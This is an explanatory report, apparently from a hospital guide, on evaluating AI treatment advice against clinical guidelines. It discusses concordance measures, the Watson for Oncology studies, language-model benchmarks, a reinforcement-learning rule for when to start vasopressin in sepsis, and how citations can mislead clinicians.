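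In the first case, a doctor could pass by keeping the vasopressor and giving a small amount of fluid while watching the woman's breathing, if the specialists had scored that plan as acceptable. A doctor who rejected both parts of the advice would fail, because the woman's blood pressure still needs treatment.

With ten debriefs in the first month and two updates, each doctor would spend a little over four hours on this training in the first year, not counting the consultants' reviews. That is about 58 hours for all 14 doctors, which the hospital should include in the system's cost when deciding whether to buy it.

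## Comparing AI treatment advice with clinical guidelines

The sepsis ward's 12-case test depends on specialists agreeing in advance which treatments are acceptable. A hospital cannot convene such a panel for every drug and dose its software might suggest, but it can compare the software's advice with a published guideline. The usual measure is guideline concordance, or how often the two match. The same advice can score about 50% or about 80% depending on how the hospital sets up the comparison.

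### What makes a comparison fair

A match between the AI's advice and a guideline means little unless both concern the same decision. The recommender that suggested another litre of fluid for the woman with heart failure is an example of how they can concern different ones.

| What the hospital has to settle | What could go wrong with the sepsis recommender |
|---|---|
| The same patient group | The guideline is for adults with sepsis, but the software might also advise on patients whose blood pressure is low because of bleeding |
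| The same set of options | The panel recommends norepinephrine by name, but the software offers only "one vasopressor", so nobody can score its choice of drug |
| The same decision point | The panel's advice on fluid volume covers the first three hours, but the software works in four-hour blocks |
| A dated version of the guideline | Advice that matched the previous edition may not match the 2026 one |
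| A rule for cases the guideline doesn't cover | The panel leaves further fluid to the doctor's judgement, so neither giving it nor withholding it can count as a match |

The result of comparing AI advice with guidelines can depend on how recent the guidelines are. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 copies of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that turns guidelines and newer evidence into advice on each condition. In those nine months, the editors had made substantive clinical changes to 140 of the 354 US topics. A hospital that scored its software against the older copy could mark good advice as wrong and outdated advice as right.

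When a guideline allows several options, matching it doesn't show that the AI chose well between them. For example, the sepsis panel accepts either norepinephrine or epinephrine when the patient's heart is also impaired, so software that picked between the two at random would match the guideline every time.

### A worked example with 100 patients

Suppose the hospital runs a recommender on 100 patients with sepsis. Two reviewers who haven't seen its advice decide whether the 2026 guideline gives a definite recommendation for each patient. They find one for 80 patients. The AI's advice matches the guideline for 72 of these, so concordance is 72 ÷ 80 = 90%. With only 80 patients, the true rate could plausibly be between 81% and 95%.

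The reviewers then sort the eight mismatches, ideally without knowing which plan came from the AI:

| Verdict | Patients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4 | No vasopressor for a patient whose pressure stays at 55 mm Hg after enough fluid |
| Justified exception | 3 | Less than the usual fluid for a patient on dialysis whose lungs are already congested |
| Outdated guidance | 1 | A treatment that a large trial supported after the panel had finished its work |

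The AI therefore gave acceptable advice in four of the eight mismatches, for a total of 76 of the 80 covered patients. That total is correct only if all 72 matches were good advice. The reviewers should check a sample of the matches, because a guideline can be wrong for a particular patient. If the AI recommended the full volume of fluid for another dialysis patient with congested lungs, the advice would count as a success in the concordance figure.

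In a yes-or-no count, a forgotten blood test also counts the same as a dangerous drug. Bergamaschi and colleagues instead grade each plan on four levels. The top level includes reasonable alternatives, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. The other three levels are minor deviations that are safe, moderate ones that matter clinically, and major ones such as an unsafe dose. A hospital could grade its four errors the same way.

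The 90% concordance doesn't measure how good the AI's advice was for the 20 patients the guideline doesn't cover. Concordance would be 90% whether the advice was good for all 20, making it good for 96 of the 100 patients, or bad for all 20, making it good for only 76.

The hospital also can't assume that the AI did about as well with these patients as with the rest. Guidelines often don't cover patients who have several illnesses or haven't responded to the usual treatment, and the sepsis model did worse in complicated cases. The hospital would have to judge the advice for these 20 patients another way, such as with a specialist panel, and report the result separately.

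### Watson for Oncology and the tumour boards

Many studies compare an AI's advice with the decisions of local clinicians instead of a guideline. Clinicians have their own habits, and sometimes good reasons for departing from a guideline. Software can apparently copy a hospital's doctors well without following the guideline. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer software, lists a study in which a model learned to predict a breast cancer team's decisions. In one analysis, the model identified 93% of the patients for whom the team recommended chemotherapy, while the European guideline identified only 55%.

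The best-known figures of this kind are now historical and come from IBM's Watson for Oncology. IBM developed the system with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and included guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals, mostly in Asia, then compared its lists with the decisions of their tumour boards, in which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists choose a treatment together.

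Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine such studies. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, examined 235 patients with stomach cancer in Qingdao, China. In Bangkok, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, compared 313 pairs of treatments, one from Watson and one from the patient's doctors. Each study's results give very different percentages under different rules:

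| Study | Stricter rule | Agreement | Looser rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 1,738 patients with full data | Watson "recommended" the board's choice | 55% | Watson "recommended" it or listed it "for consideration" | 84% |
| Tian and colleagues | Watson's list as it stood | 54.5% | The list with one local drug combination added | 77.9% |
| Suwanvecho and colleagues | Identical treatments | 53% | Identical, or both acceptable to a panel | 70% |

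In the Qingdao study, Chinese doctors drew more on Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer and often used a drug combination that Watson couldn't recommend, which accounted for 55 of the 107 disagreements. The researchers had also excluded 63 patients whose cases Watson didn't cover. Counting these as disagreements would lower the agreement rate from 54.5% to 43%. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review in which economic constraints were the main reason the software and doctors disagreed.

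Tian and colleagues also followed the patients and found that those whose treatment matched Watson's list survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. This is weaker evidence for Watson than it looks, partly because patients with early cancer, who live longer anyway, were more likely to have a matching treatment. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for stage, but doctors may have departed from standard treatment for frail patients in ways the records don't show. Among patients with the most advanced cancer, survival did not differ significantly. To show that following Watson's advice helped patients, a study would have to assign them to it at random.

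The Bangkok study used the most careful standard. Four cancer specialists, who didn't know which treatments came from Watson, found Watson's option unacceptable in 24% of pairs and the doctors' in 15%. But "acceptable" meant that a treatment complied with the hospital's own practices, so the panel was still judging by local custom. The panel also didn't review identical pairs, so two identical outdated treatments would have counted as agreement. In one rectal cancer case, the panel rejected two differing treatments as out of date. Several of the researchers worked for IBM.

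### How well language models follow treatment guidelines

Language models performed poorly in the first large test on real hospital records. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and models derived from it on the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, pancreatitis or diverticulitis (an inflammation of the bowel). Data-use rules kept the researchers from testing GPT-4.

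The models recommended the obvious treatments. Llama 2 recommended removing the appendix for 97.5% of the patients who had that operation and whose appendicitis it had diagnosed correctly. But the models rarely recommended surgery for a perforated bowel or drainage of infected tissue around the pancreas, and they often left out antibiotics for appendicitis.

Hager and colleagues based the expected treatments on both guidelines and the treatment each patient had received, so their scores combine agreement with guidelines and agreement with doctors. They also scored a treatment only in patients who had received it, so the method could detect undertreatment but not overtreatment. For example, a model that recommended surgery for everyone with appendicitis would have scored 100% for surgery.

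Later systems do much better on records from the same database. Bao and colleagues compared their decision agent, which chooses from fixed lists of options, with agents built on language models. An evaluator judged the drug orders for 355 emergency admissions against guidelines:

| Source of the drug orders | Share judged to follow guidelines |
|---|---|
| Decision agent | 88.2% |
| Hospital care documented on the first day | 81.4% |
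| Agent using Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% |
| Agent using GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6% |
| Agent using GLM-5 | 58.7% |

These figures cover only admissions that all the systems usually diagnosed correctly, so they leave out the harm from treating the wrong disease. The hospital's figure may also be too low if its staff gave drugs without recording them. Treating patients more consistently isn't always better, either. The decision agent chose surgery for all 147 appendicitis patients it had diagnosed correctly, while the hospital operated on 92.5% of them. Some of the other 11 patients may have had good reasons to avoid an operation.

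Models also recognise more guideline recommendations than they follow. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and wrote a conversation around each one for *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 recognised 71% to 90% of the recommendations contained in the conversations. When the models had to continue the conversations, they followed only 22% to 63% of the recommendations, with GPT-5 performing best.

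Google designed AMIE, the conversation system behind g-AMIE, to consult guidelines and drug formularies while planning care over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin and colleagues, a 2025 preprint published in *Nature* in 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases. Specialists judged AMIE's management no worse than the physicians', and rated its treatments as more precise and its plans as better aligned with guidelines. But the researchers designed the cases to reflect British guidance and BMJ Best Practice, so the result is little evidence of how AMIE would perform for patients like the 20 in the worked example, for whom no guidance exists.

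Bergamaschi and colleagues, also mostly at Google, tested newer models on 3,200 scenarios generated from BMJ Best Practice. Without any reference text, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced top-grade plans 83.1% of the time, and major deviations were below 1% for every model. The models did worse at choosing treatments than at listing possible diagnoses. They also scored 11 points higher on average with American scenarios than with matched international ones, which resembles Watson's trouble in Qingdao. The researchers used Gemini to write the scenarios and grade the answers, which could favour Gemini models.

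### Should an AI stay within the guideline?

Tan and colleagues regard adherence to guidelines as crucial for earning the trust of clinicians and patients. On this view, software should flag every departure from a guideline, and someone should justify it before acting on it. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. A guideline panel weighs evidence from many patients, including harms that one doctor might never see.
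2. AI advice that departs from the guideline may be an error, a justified exception or a sign that the guideline is out of date.
3. A clinician can't tell which from the advice alone.
4. The clinician therefore needs to know about the departure and to have a reason for accepting it.

The third step is the most persuasive. In the worked example, a doctor who accepted all eight departures without checking would have made four errors. The drawback is extra work, and the amount depends on how well the guideline fits the hospital. Eight flags in 80 patients are manageable, but in Qingdao, flagging every disagreement with Watson would have interrupted almost half of all decisions, mostly because of one missing drug combination. Doctors would soon have learned to dismiss the flags.

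Flagging only departures from guidelines could also make advice that matches them look safer than it is, as with the dialysis patient who gets the full recommended volume of fluid. Recommendations differ in strength too, so a departure from a strong recommendation based on large trials needs a much better reason than a departure from a suggestion based on very uncertain evidence.

Sivaraman and colleagues argue that guidelines for straightforward sepsis are already well established, so AI advice may largely be "a proxy for existing guidelines" and change little even if it is accurate. They think AI is more promising for complex cases, because doctors are less certain what to do and treatment varies widely.

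Doctors often don't follow the guidelines even in simple cases, contrary to the assumption behind this argument. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 scenarios and then revise them after seeing an AI's recommendation. The share of plans in the top grade rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% in specialist cases. OncoDoc2, an older program that helped breast cancer teams apply guidelines, had a similar effect. According to the review of cancer software, the teams' decisions agreed with the program's recommendations 72.9% of the time without it and 93.4% with it.

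The gain in the Google study is probably smaller than it appears. More than half of the scenarios were outside ordinary primary care, and the physicians had a second chance to think about each case. The grading also penalised omitted steps more than unnecessary ones, which favours long lists of tests and referrals. Still, software can help a patient by reminding a doctor of a forgotten safety check, even if the advice contains nothing new.

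Another problem with Sivaraman and colleagues' view is that AI advice could be most useful where nobody can check it against a guideline. Their own model gave poor advice in many of these cases. Whether an AI should go beyond the guideline therefore depends on what other evidence supports its advice. A study of vasopressin shows how hard such evidence is to obtain.

### Learning when to start vasopressin

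International guidelines suggest that doctors consider adding the vasopressor vasopressin when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise a patient's blood pressure enough, but randomised trials offer little guidance on exactly when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start the drug.

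The software learned from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. For each hour after shock began, it chose whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The researchers compared its choices with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at other US hospitals.

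| | Doctors' decisions | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kg a minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of death in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule's recommendations (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this odds ratio corresponds to about 35% dying.

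The rule differs much more clearly from what doctors do than from what guidelines recommend. The panel behind the 2021 sepsis guideline said its members usually started vasopressin at norepinephrine doses between 0.25 and 0.5. The median dose at which the rule starts vasopressin is just below that range, but the panel was describing its members' practice, not making a recommendation. A concordance score would be of little use here because the guideline leaves open most of the decisions the rule covers.

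The evidence on survival is suggestive but not strong enough on its own to change practice. Doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for withholding vasopressin, and those reasons could also have affected who died. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for this in several ways, such as checking whether their method showed an effect on an outcome that vasopressin couldn't plausibly influence. These checks make hidden bias less likely but can't rule it out.

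Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's review of the study, *OVISS*. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautioned that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any time limit.

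The rule would have given vasopressin to about 5,700 more of the 10,217 patients. A hospital that wanted to use the rule would do best to join a randomised trial of its timing. If the trial succeeded, the next guideline could include the rule, and following it would no longer go beyond the guideline.

### Putting the guideline passage next to the advice

A clinician can check a recommendation faster if the relevant guideline passage appears on the same screen. Software based on a language model can do this in four steps:

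1. It selects the guidelines that might apply to the patient.
2. It extracts the passages for this kind of patient.
3. The model writes a plan with those passages in its input.
4. The screen shows the plan beside the passage, with the guideline's name, region and date.

Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash included the right topic among its choices in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the disease was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of cases where the diagnosis was still open. Such a system is therefore safer for choosing an antibiotic for known pneumonia than for advising on a breathless patient without a diagnosis.

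Short passages worked better than whole topics for every model, probably because a full topic contains advice for many other kinds of patient. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.2% with exactly the right extract and 83.1% with no reference text.

The library also has to be current. On questions where the guidance had recently changed, the new edition raised the models' scores by an average of 15 points, while the old edition made every model do worse than it did with no text. Text from the wrong region had a similar effect to the old edition. A hospital that installs a guideline library and forgets to update it could get worse advice than if it had never installed one.

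Developers can also encode a guideline as a decision tree. Bergamaschi and colleagues did this automatically to create their test cases. In their example for atrial fibrillation, an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, while a stable one needs drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots. With a tree, the software can easily show which branch the patient is on and which facts put them there, and it can report a gap when no branch fits. But someone has to check the tree against the guideline, and the researchers found occasional errors in theirs.

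Treatment also depends on facts that may rule out the usual choice. Bao and colleagues' agent checks each drug order against the patient's allergies and kidney function. One patient with appendicitis was allergic to cefaclor, an antibiotic. The agent's first two choices each included a related drug, and the check flagged the allergy both times. The agent then chose metronidazole and ciprofloxacin. A reviewer can see the three choices and why the patient didn't get the first one, which is the kind of reason supporters of flagging want.

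### Citations that mislead

An accurately quoted guideline passage can still seem to support the wrong treatment. Suppose the recommender suggests another litre for the woman with heart failure and displays the sepsis panel's advice on initial fluid beside the suggestion. She has already received that initial amount, but a busy doctor could easily think the passage supports the extra litre. A better screen would read "30 mL/kg: already given. No fixed recommendation on further fluid."

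Models that cite from memory make cruder mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the eight models named the right guideline for only 4% to 30% of recommendations, even though they recognised most of the content. A doctor might not have time to look up the named guideline, and one who did would often find nothing relevant.

Published papers contain the same kind of error. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a study by Hager and colleagues for the claim that language models diagnosed more accurately than physicians, but the study found that the models did significantly worse. The reference is real, so a reader who only checked that it existed would be misled.

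In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians gave up right answers much more often when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer. A weak citation may therefore do more harm than no citation.

Systems designed around guidelines also make mistakes in their explanations. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* describes one that advises on breathing support. Reviewers examined 20 patients' charts and found inaccurate or incomplete explanations in six, with clinically significant problems in three. Twenty charts are too few to give a reliable error rate, but these errors show that a hospital shouldn't rely on such explanations without checking them.

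Software can check that a quoted passage appears in the stated edition, but it is much harder to automate judging whether the passage applies to this patient at this point in treatment. The sepsis ward's clinical champions could judge this during the silent period by reading the cited passage for each hidden recommendation they review.
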